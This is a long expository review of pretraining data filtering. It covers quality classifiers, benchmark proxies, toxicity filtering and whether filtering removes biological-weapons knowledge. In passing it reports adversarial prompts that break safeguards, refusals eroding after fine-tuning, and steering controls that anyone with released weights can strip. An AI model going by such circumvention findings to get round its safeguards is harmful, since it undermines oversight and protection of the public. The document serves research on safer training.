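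### A test of whether the score measures quality

If a score measures quality in general, cleaner text should sometimes teach a model more about messy text than the messy text does. Nait Saada and colleagues formalise this by calling dataset C better conditioned than dataset D if a model trained on C predicts D's text at least as well as a model given the same amount of training on D. With perfect optimisation and plenty of data, the model trained on D would always do at least as well, but in practice the model trained on C can do better because noise slows learning.

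They first checked the definition on text they had deliberately damaged by shuffling the tokens in a varying share of documents. Models trained on less damaged sets usually did better on more damaged ones, except when none of the training text was shuffled. The pattern changed little between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, but it held over a narrower range with longer training.

Sets chosen by an OpenOrca classifier showed no such order. When the researchers divided the pool into separate score bands, text with average scores was better conditioned than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%. A model trained on average pages could predict the top-scoring pages better than a model trained on the top-scoring pages themselves. The researchers suggest that the middle band may be more diverse. If so, this is direct evidence that a very strict cutoff selects too narrow a corpus.

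The test is hard to pass, because a chemistry textbook could be excellent training text and still teach a model little about predicting football reports. A score that fails the test may still measure usefulness for particular tasks, but a developer can't treat it as a scale from noise to clean text.

### What the score rewards

The OpenOrca classifier learned to give short pages higher scores because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples didn't remove this bias, but matching the lengths of the web examples to those of the OpenOrca examples did. The KnowledgePile classifier had no such bias.

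Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how writing style affects classifier scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value on a scale of roughly 0 to 5, including FineWeb-Edu's.

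Rewriting raised the average score from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 with both NemoCurator Mixtral and NemoCurator Nemotron. According to the paper's summary, rewriting would reverse the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7% of documents. The detailed results, for a cutoff of 3, give 6% for FineWeb-Edu, 5% for the Nemotron classifier and just over 7% for the Mixtral one. In a separate sample of 26 subject areas, rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score in every one.

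A customer's account of a cup of chocolate-and-rose tea scored 0.52 at first, and 2.76 once it had a heading and called the customer "the user". The score of a post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson on binary code, which already scored 4.17, hardly changed.

The result shows that style affects the score, but not all of the increase is error. The instructions behind FineWeb-Edu's ratings explicitly reward coherent, clear writing, and a rewrite may remove clutter that makes a page harder to learn from, though it can also remove something valuable. The invented forum post about an overdose would probably score higher as an encyclopaedia entry, but it would no longer show how a frightened relative writes. Finding out how much of the increase is deserved would require training models on both versions.

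Human ratings suggest that the classifier scores documents too high at least partly because the language model that supplied its training labels did too. Three students rated each of 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of a similar language model. The researchers picked these documents from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

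### Benchmarks as a second proxy

Developers usually judge a filter by benchmark scores, which are a proxy for what they want the model to do. If the classifier and the benchmark favour the same kind of text, scores can keep rising while the model gets worse at other tasks.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, show how little a score needs to capture to raise benchmark results. They ignored quality and looked only at word frequencies. Let Q(w) be the frequency of word w in seven benchmarks and P(w) its frequency in the corpus. Their measure of mismatch is

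−Σ Q(w) · log P(w),

which is lower when the corpus often uses the benchmarks' words. They ranked documents in DCLM's corpus by how much removing each one would reduce the mismatch, then kept 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. Every model had about 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 70 billion tokens, with three runs per setting.

Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose with every stricter cutoff, by about 14 percentage points for each bit the mismatch fell. Average accuracy on four other tasks moved up and down with no trend. When the starting corpus was FineWeb-Edu, keeping 20% of it raised the average on the targeted benchmarks from 59.1% to 61.9%. The average on the other tasks went from 42.6% to 43.4%, a change smaller than the spread between runs. The experiment shows that a model can improve steadily on chosen benchmarks without improving generally. It doesn't show that word counts can replace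 a quality filter, because both corpora had already been quality-filtered.

The wording of a benchmark matters partly because of how researchers score base models. In these tests, the software picks the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability, rather than having the model write an answer, so familiarity with the vocabulary can help.

Wettig and colleagues also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on held-out text. It was 12.1 for the model trained on the unfiltered pool, 14.7 after FineWeb-Edu's filter and 14.0 after DCLM's, even though both filters raised benchmark accuracy. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the loss by 0.19 nats per token. A model trained on random pages with FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats had a perplexity of 12.9, and got 84% of that filter's benchmark gain with a third of the increase in loss. The higher loss confirms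 that the filters specialise the model, though it isn't necessarily bad, since much broad web text isn't worth predicting well.

Quality filters can also favour benchmark questions. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, mixed 35 benchmark questions and their answers into 99,965 web documents and ranked everything with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier placed all the sampled questions from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If such questions have leaked onto the web and rank as highly there, keeping only the top 5% makes them 20 times as common in the corpus. This is the maximum possible increase, 1/α, where α is the fraction kept. Leaked questions on real pages may rank lower because adverts and other text surround them.

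Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the training data of Olmo 2, which included DCLM's corpus, compared with 1% for its predecessor. Some matches are meaningless, such as generic questions that could appear in any quiz. Olmo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, but models from other developers showed similar gaps, so the matched questions may be easier. Leakage explains little of Kim and colleagues' result. In a comparison using DCLM's corpus, the gain fell from 4.1 points to 3.4 when they deleted documents that overlapped with the benchmarks and retrained.

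For their own French and English models, Godey and colleagues built a classifier that rewards accuracy, clarity and grammar instead of educational value. It didn't rank the hidden questions especially high. A language model judge rated the resulting models' writing above that of comparable models, but their benchmark scores were weaker. Other design choices may have contributed to the low scores. In a smaller trial, 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the top 10% of data by this classifier had done about as well on benchmarks as models trained on FineWeb-Edu.

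### Noise removal or resemblance to the test

Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using a quality filter to remove bad text at scale rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset. If filtering helps because it removes bad text, it should help on nearly every task, and the gains should level off once that text is gone. If it helps because the remaining text resembles the benchmarks, the gains should continue under very strict cutoffs, but only on tasks that match the remaining text.

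Their results suggest that both explanations apply, to degrees that depend on the cutoff. Under loose cutoffs, accuracy improves and the loss on most reference sets falls, as we would expect under both explanations. Under strict cutoffs, ARC-Easy accuracy keeps rising, but so does the loss on much of the reference set, which noise removal alone can't explain. The researchers suggest that the reference documents most like the web are probably the worst ones. However, the decile analysis shows only that those documents are less like ARC-Easy, which would also be true of a well-written story or conversation.

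Mohri and colleagues found that large models trained for long enough tolerate junk data and can even gain from it. So if filtering helped only by removing noise, the best cutoff should loosen as compute grows. Nait Saada and colleagues saw no clear trend in the best cutoff, but their largest listed run used about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, just below the level at which it loosened in the BETR experiments.

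The evidence for resemblance is strongest for FineWeb-Edu, since most of its benchmark gain comes from its mix of topics and formats. DCLM's classifier relies more on selection within those categories, which could mean that it removes noise or that it favours a question-and-answer style. To find out which, a developer could compare cutoffs on tasks and text unlike both the reference set and the usual benchmarks. Gao's 13 tasks came closer to this than ARC-Easy alone, which may be one reason Gao found a decline that did not appear in most later experiments.

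## What models fail to learn when toxic text is removed

Developers filter out toxic text so that a model will write less abuse. But the model also learns to recognise abuse largely from the same text, so filtering can weaken that ability too. A model has to recognise abuse to moderate a forum, turn down a request for a threatening letter, or help someone who received one.

Researchers usually measure how toxic a model's output is by giving the model the start of a text and scoring its continuations with Perspective. They measure how well the model recognizes toxicity by asking it to label texts, or by training a small classifier on its internal activations. A lower cutoff on Perspective's scale removes more text.

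### Early results from 2021

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing every document with a toxicity score above a cutoff of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. In the table, the chance of toxic output is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt scores above 0.5.

| Model | Documents kept | Chance of toxic output | Loss on text scoring below 0.1 | Loss on text scoring 0.5 or more |
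|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Cutoff 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Cutoff 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Cutoff 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| Unfiltered, 417 million parameters | 100% | – | 2.55 | 2.91 |

The strictest cutoff raised the loss on toxic text by 0.90 nats per token, so the model gave each token, on average, about 40% of its former probability. The loosest cutoff, which removes everything that scores above 0.2, was enough to cause more than half of that increase. The small unfiltered model in the last row was slightly worse than the most strictly filtered model on harmless text but much better on toxic text, so the filtered model's higher loss on toxic text doesn't come from general weakness.

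The models' ability to recognize toxic text fell less. Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on each model's internal representations, and the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.78 to 0.73 at the strictest cutoff.

The filter also made the models worse at predicting text by and about minority groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more on sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English, which were already harder for the unfiltered model, than on tweets in white-aligned English.

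Perspective's automatic toxicity scores become unreliable at strict cutoffs. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human raters judged far fewer of the highest-scoring outputs toxic than the scores suggested, and after the strongest interventions most of those outputs were false alarms. Perspective also rated the strictest model as more toxic after prompts in African American English than after prompts in white-aligned English, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both.

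Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage from detoxification methods more broadly, including ones that steer a finished model's output. They traced it to misleading correlations in toxicity datasets. Their result is evidence against relying at any stage on classifiers trained on such datasets, but only indirect evidence about filtering training data.

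Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a different score. They wrote short "trigger phrases" typical of the views they wanted to remove, such as a white-supremacist slogan, and used a language model to calculate how likely each phrase was to follow the start of each document. A high likelihood suggests that the document expresses similar views. Removing the documents above a threshold shrank the corpus by 3.7%, and models trained on the rest produced less toxic text.

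Eleven of the researchers' colleagues labelled a sample of documents. Of those the filter flagged, 9.43% were harmful, while 5.86% explained harmful views or argued against them. So for every 100 harmful documents, the filter caught about 62 that could help a model learn what is wrong with the harmful ones. Most of the rest were harmless.

Models trained on filtered text did slightly worse on two tests of word prediction. Ngo and colleagues suspected that the tests favored models trained on toxic text, since 2.3% of the examples in one test contained words from a blocklist. But when they removed such examples, a small model trained on unfiltered text still predicted the last word of a passage correctly more often than one trained on blocklist-filtered text (48.9% versus 46.2%).

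### A sweep that measured both abilities

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* covers the range of toxicity cutoffs that Perspective's documentation recommends. The set-up on C4 is the same as in the paper's quality sweep, except that the inverse filter drops the least toxic documents. The last three columns give percentage changes relative to the model trained on the full corpus.

| Perspective cutoff | Data kept | Recognition | Toxic generation | Question answering |
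|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (drops scores below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

The researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from every recognition dataset before testing it. The models trained on filtered text were therefore worse at recognising toxic text even after being trained directly to do it.

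Tightening the cutoff further reduces toxic generation less for each point of recognition lost. Going from no filter to a cutoff of 0.5 reduced toxic generation by about 19 points per point of recognition lost, while going from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced it by only 5. On the Pile, the other corpus in the study, the figures are 17 and 4. Each setting had only one model, so the small differences between neighbouring cutoffs may be noise, but recognition fell at every cutoff on both corpora.

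Most of the drop at 0.3 came from two deliberately difficult sets of hate speech. Accuracy on the harder one fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, while accuracy on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. Testing recognition on ToxiGen alone would have missed nearly all of the drop.

Toxicity filtering also made models worse at question answering, though the questions had nothing to do with toxicity. The paper suggests that the smaller corpus may be the cause. Corpus size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the quality filter that kept only 46% of C4 raised the average score. Documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as the average C4 document, and books scored high for both toxicity and quality. A toxicity filter therefore removes a lot of long, well-written prose.

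A cutoff of 0.5 removed 24% of the data here, but Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6% of C4 documents score that high. Their version of C4 had already been filtered with the obscenity word list, while the data here had not. The 24% is also probably a share of tokens rather than documents, because the word list removed 21% of this corpus, which matches the share of tokens it removes from C4 but not the share of documents.

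### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Most people now use language models that have been through post-training, in which developers teach them to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model pretrained on more toxic text is easier to detoxify during post-training.

Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step. Every model got the same amount of clean text from C4, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as the share of 4chan rose.

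Before any post-training, models trained with more 4chan data generally produced more toxic output, but they were also better at recognizing toxic text on ToxiGen. Their general ability hardly changed. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%.

Li and colleagues trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Each probe is a simple linear classifier that predicts toxicity from the head's activations. The average probe was only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none. But the number of heads with highly accurate probes also rose, and the main detoxification method uses only the best heads.

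That method, activation steering, shifts the activations of 30 heads away from the toxicity direction found with the probes as the model writes. Li and colleagues tried three strengths of steering, a prompt asking for respectful output, and standard post-training methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss on ordinary web text measures how much each treatment damages the model.

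| Treatment | ToxiGen prompts: clean / 10% | RealToxicityPrompts: clean / 10% | Loss: clean / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
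| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data ended up less toxic than the clean model under every treatment. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage under medium and strong steering, which damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one. The 4chan model under medium steering had about the same loss as the clean model under strong steering (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from the web (14.3 against 13.3). The results for weak steering and DPO are more convincing because the two models' losses were nearly equal.

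With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, 10% and 15% worked about equally well, and 20% worked less well. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the 4chan data helped very little at any share.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised to break their safeguards. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With only 200 prompts, a gap of that size could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

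Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data. Their models are small, and the training runs were about a thousandth the length of Beam's. Steering requires access to the model's activations whenever it generates text, and anyone with the weights can turn it off, leaving a model more toxic than the model trained without 4chan data. The smallest nonzero share of 4chan data they tested was 5%, many times the share of C4 documents that score as toxic. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding a large amount of toxic text, while a developer choosing a cutoff usually has to decide whether to keep a small amount.

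### Why zero examples can hurt recognition

Suppose 1% of a million documents are hostile, and the phrase "people like that" appears in one in 20 hostile documents and one in 1,000 others. The phrase then appears in 500 hostile documents and 990 harmless ones. A model trained on all the documents predicts the next words better if it treats the phrase as a sign of possible hostility. After a perfect filter, the phrase appears only in the 990 harmless documents, so a model trained on what remains has no evidence linking it to hostility.

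Li and colleagues suggest a second reason, based on how networks store concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than independent directions in its activations, so some concepts must overlap. In a toy network with twelve features and four dimensions, a feature overlapped less with the others as its training data increased. If toxicity overlaps with an unrelated concept, steering against toxicity also suppresses that concept.

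Adding toxic data to training doesn't necessarily separate a model's representation of toxicity from the groups that toxic text attacks. Li and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction in two of their models, and the two still seem mixed up in both. The clean model's list includes "Gay", and the list for the model trained with 25% 4chan data includes "Jews".

Removing a whole field of knowledge has a different effect from removing toxic text. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text and found that their models could still tell medical tokens from others almost as well as an unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. They then trained the models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with individual medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused few ordinary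 ones. The model trained with whole medical documents removed learned the task badly and refused both kinds of question at similar rates.

Their explanation is that medical words are unfamiliar to a model that has never trained on them, and unfamiliarity is easy to detect, whereas insults usually consist of words the model knows well from other contexts. The medical models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A model trained without abuse may similarly struggle to tell a threat from a report of a threat. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) conjectures that filtering can suppress precise knowledge but not tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require it.

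### Rewritten and labelled text

A developer who doesn't want raw abuse in the corpus can rewrite it instead of removing it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) graded web text for harm from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote text graded 1 to 3 so that it explained the harmful material in context. In one example, a museum-style listing for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Text graded 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and those dialogues then became short essays on why the request was wrong.

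They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations and gave each one standard safety training, after which every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The models differed only after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which often erodes refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Compliance |
|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
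| Only text graded 0 | 43.8% |
| Text graded 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral essays | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues attribute the rise in the second row to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. The result is consistent with that explanation, but the test measures compliance, and a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply. The later rows don't show that exposure to abuse helps either, because refusal dialogues teach the tested behaviour directly and might have helped just as much alongside unfiltered text. The table doesn't include that combination.

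Maini and colleagues also tried labelling unsafe passages, which keeps the original wording. They inserted a special warning token throughout these passages. While the model wrote, software discarded the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token. Compliance with harmful requests fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the token only during fine-tuning. The method is related to conditional training, which Korbak and colleagues tested in 2023 on much smaller models.

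Training on raw abuse teaches a model how abusive people write and makes it more likely to write that way itself. Labelling the abuse teaches the model the same wording but gives the developer a signal for steering its output. Rewriting the abuse keeps the facts and adds a judgement, but loses the slang, coded phrases and rhythm. A model trained only on rewrites could explain exactly what lynching postcards were and still fail to recognize a new racist joke.

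Language models are also poor at replacing the toxic text that filtering removes. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had language models write toxic versions of neutral sentences, then trained other models on the pairs to clean up toxic text. Those models performed up to 30% worse than ones trained on human-written toxic text, because the synthetic insults used a small, repetitive vocabulary.

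*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on a corpus rewritten to remove toxicity generated much less toxic text, wrote slightly worse, and performed almost the same on other tasks. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and suppresses the influence of individual harmful tokens during training, which cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten.

### When in training to introduce unsafe topics

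Maini and colleagues applied their changes from the first token. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting point. Three of its 1.7-billion-parameter models switched from purely safe text to a mixture with rewrites and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens. A fourth was trained only on safe text.

Before post-training, the model that saw only safe text was the most likely to continue harmful prompts. With ordinary sampling, starting safety interventions after 20% or 60% of pretraining produced the safest models, both before post-training and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. When sampling also used warning tokens to discard risky continuations, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best.

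Starting at the beginning also gave the clearest internal distinction between safe and unsafe documents, as measured by probes. With ordinary sampling, though, the models that distinguished them best weren't the safest. Better recognition gives a safety method more information to use, but doesn't by itself make a model behave well.

A model that starts on the new text later also sees less of it, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effect of amount. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so amount alone can't explain the results. Differences in factual knowledge may also have contributed. On a trivia test, the model that started at 0% scored 12.7%, while the one that saw only safe text scored 6.0%.

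Adding safety text very late in pretraining can also help. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares safety text with ordinary web text in the last 500 million tokens. On one set of unsafe prompts, the safety text reduced the later erosion of refusals from 51.2% to 35.7%. A single pass over 219 million tokens of safety text worked just as well on that set, so repetition doesn't explain the effect.

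### How much toxic text to keep

The case for filtering is strongest for a model that generates text but never has to recognise toxicity. The developer of a story generator for children could use a cutoff of 0.3, which halved toxic generation, and accept that the model would be worse at recognising toxic text. A general assistant needs that ability because users will paste in abuse and ask about it. A cutoff of around 0.5 or looser suits it better, since stricter cutoffs in the sweep on C4 and the Pile lost much more recognition for each further reduction in toxic output.

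Developers still filter out toxic text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing not-safe-for-work content, and *Apertus* (2025), on an open multilingual model, describes dropping the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages. Neither policy conflicts with the evidence for keeping some toxic text, provided that enough remains below the cutoff and that it includes the right kinds of text. A percentage can't guarantee this, particularly outside English, where classifiers can mistake local idioms and reclaimed slurs for abuse, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

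The evidence gives little reason to add 4chan deliberately, but more reason to stop discarding text in which abuse appears with some context, such as counterspeech, court reports or the invented forum post about a brother's overdose. Such text shows a model both the abusive words and how people respond to them. For text about misbehaving AI systems, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly recommends adding more good examples, giving context for the bad ones, and removing only the most harmful.

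Deciding whether to remove toxic text is harder when the model's weights will be released. A company that runs its own model can steer it and filter its output, so it can accept the more toxic base model that Li and colleagues found easier to control. People who download a model can remove those controls, so what it learned in pretraining matters much more.

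## Whether filtering removes dangerous knowledge

Developers who filter out abuse usually want the model to still recognise it, but when they filter out instructions for making weapons, they want the model not to know them, so a loss of understanding counts as success. The model may still learn the hazardous material, either from documents the filter missed or from permitted ones, and the filter may also remove harmless text on related subjects. A high hazard score marks a document as dangerous, so lowering the cutoff removes more text, whereas lowering a quality cutoff removes less.

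### A word list and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* tests a filter for text related to biological weapons. Its researchers measured what their models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but harmless enough to publish. The filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subjects, and a second pass cut the list to 6,178 terms. Documents that contain fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus.
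2. A classifier reads the other documents in chunks and scores each chunk from 0 to 1. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the filter drops the document.

The word list clears more than 90% of documents by string matching, so the slower classifier runs only on the rest. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included many more scientific papers. The strong filter uses only the word list and drops every document it flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the last. The weak filter adds the classifier only in the last phase, where it drops 4.96%. A third version uses both the word list and the classifier throughout.

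| Filter | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Guessing scores 25%. In the multiple-choice column, the filters removed 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. When the options are hidden, the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to each answer separately, and the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Seeing the options together probably lets a model use general biology to rule out wrong answers. Before these tests, the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without reading the question. On the original set, always choosing the longest answer scored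 46%.

The differences among the three filters are small enough to be due to chance. Two of them have higher general averages mostly because of LAMBADA, a word-prediction test whose scores also rose by 8 to 10 points after a little extra training on multiple-choice questions. Without LAMBADA, the four averages lie between 58.3% and 59.2%, so the filters did no visible damage to general ability.

But these tests could easily miss damage to the model's knowledge of a narrow field. A random sample of the documents the weak filter removed includes a review of Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a question about protecting computer code. The researchers left virology out of their test of harmless biology because virology questions overlap with the hazardous ones, so their results don't show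 how much less useful the model would be to a virology student.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and most safeguards added after pretraining fail within a few hundred steps of that training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

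This resistance costs little to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such training run costs about $50 in computing. Suitable data may be a bigger obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. This protection depends on the data staying scarce, which a developer can't control after releasing a model.

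Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. They did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Filtering removes facts but leaves the general ability to read and reason about technical text. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied passages, but no combination of safeguards in the study withstood every attack.

The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false biology, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. They found no convincing benefit, and training on the false text often raised scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the text made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

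### Anthropic's choice of cutoff

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of detector, from simple name matching to a large language model with written instructions. The researchers had no labelled examples, so they generated harmful and harmless documents with a language model and tested the detectors on those. The large model did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and became the main filter.

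They then trained models on corpora filtered at different cutoffs, keeping the number of documents equal by starting from a larger pool. At a cutoff of 0.939, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on any of the harmless tests. Since guessing scores 25%, the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Overly strict filtering mainly lowered scores on ordinary chemistry and biology. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code held up across cutoffs, while those on mathematics were noisy.

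Choosing a classifier by its F1 score would have led a developer to the wrong filter in one case. The large model scored highest in the original comparison, but a two-step filter that combined it with the small model slightly raised the trained model's scores on the hazardous questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents in the test.

The cutoffs in the two studies, 0.0105 and 0.939, can't be compared if the scores aren't true probabilities, and they probably aren't. If they were, dropping every document above a cutoff t would suit a developer who thinks missing a hazardous document is (1 − t)/t times as bad as losing a harmless one. That ratio is about 94 at 0.0105 and about 1/15 at 0.939, so the higher cutoff would imply that losing a harmless document is about 15 times as bad as missing a hazardous one. Cutoffs can still be compared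 within one study. In *Deep Ignorance*, raising the cutoff from 0.0105 to 0.5 reduced the share of last-phase documents removed from 4.96% to 2.02%.

### Why rare topics are hard to remove

If a hazardous topic makes up a tiny part of a corpus, even a good classifier removes mostly harmless text. For example, a hypothetical corpus of a trillion tokens might contain 100 million hazardous tokens and 10 billion tokens of ordinary biology that resembles the hazardous text. The classifier would make more false alarms on biology than on other subjects.

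| | Before filtering | Higher cutoff | Lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text caught (recall) | – | 90% | 99% |
| False alarms on biology | – | 5% | 50% |
| False alarms on other text | – | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| Hazardous tokens left | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Useful biology tokens left | 10 billion | 9.5 billion | 5 billion |
| Other useful tokens left | 989.9 billion | 989.4 billion | 975.1 billion |
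| Hazardous share of removed text | – | 8.3% | 0.5% |

The higher cutoff removes about 11 harmless tokens for each hazardous one. Moving to the lower cutoff removes another 9 million hazardous tokens and almost 19 billion harmless ones, or about 2,100 harmless tokens for each hazardous one. The lower cutoff still leaves a million hazardous tokens, roughly the length of eight books, and removes half the useful biology. A pool ten times as large, with the same mix, would leave ten times as many hazardous and harmless tokens.

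The share of removed documents that are hazardous depends heavily on how common hazardous documents are in the corpus. On a test set in which more than a third of the documents were hazardous, the word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of them, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In the web corpus, it flagged 8.42% of documents. If one web document in 1,000 were hazardous and the list still caught 98% of them, only about 1.2% of the removed documents would be hazardous. Nobody has labelled enough of the corpus to know the true share of hazardous documents.

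The documents a filter misses are also unlikely to be a random sample. A classifier trained on scientific papers may overlook the same information in a lecture transcript or in another language. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams for the classifier's training set. All of that set was in English, and they suspect translation exercises caused some of the classifier's false alarms.

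### Dropping tokens instead of documents

A 2,000-token newspaper article about a new hospital might contain 60 tokens on a surgical technique that a developer wants to remove. A document filter must either keep those 60 tokens or lose the other 1,940. A token filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would remove 54 of the 60 and about 19 of the rest.

Short passages matter because a model can learn from them. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, which picked up some basic French from brief quotations in those pages. To test token filtering safely, they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their filter would probably remove the mention of naloxone from the invented forum post about an overdose and leave the swearing, which is roughly the opposite of what a toxicity filter would do.

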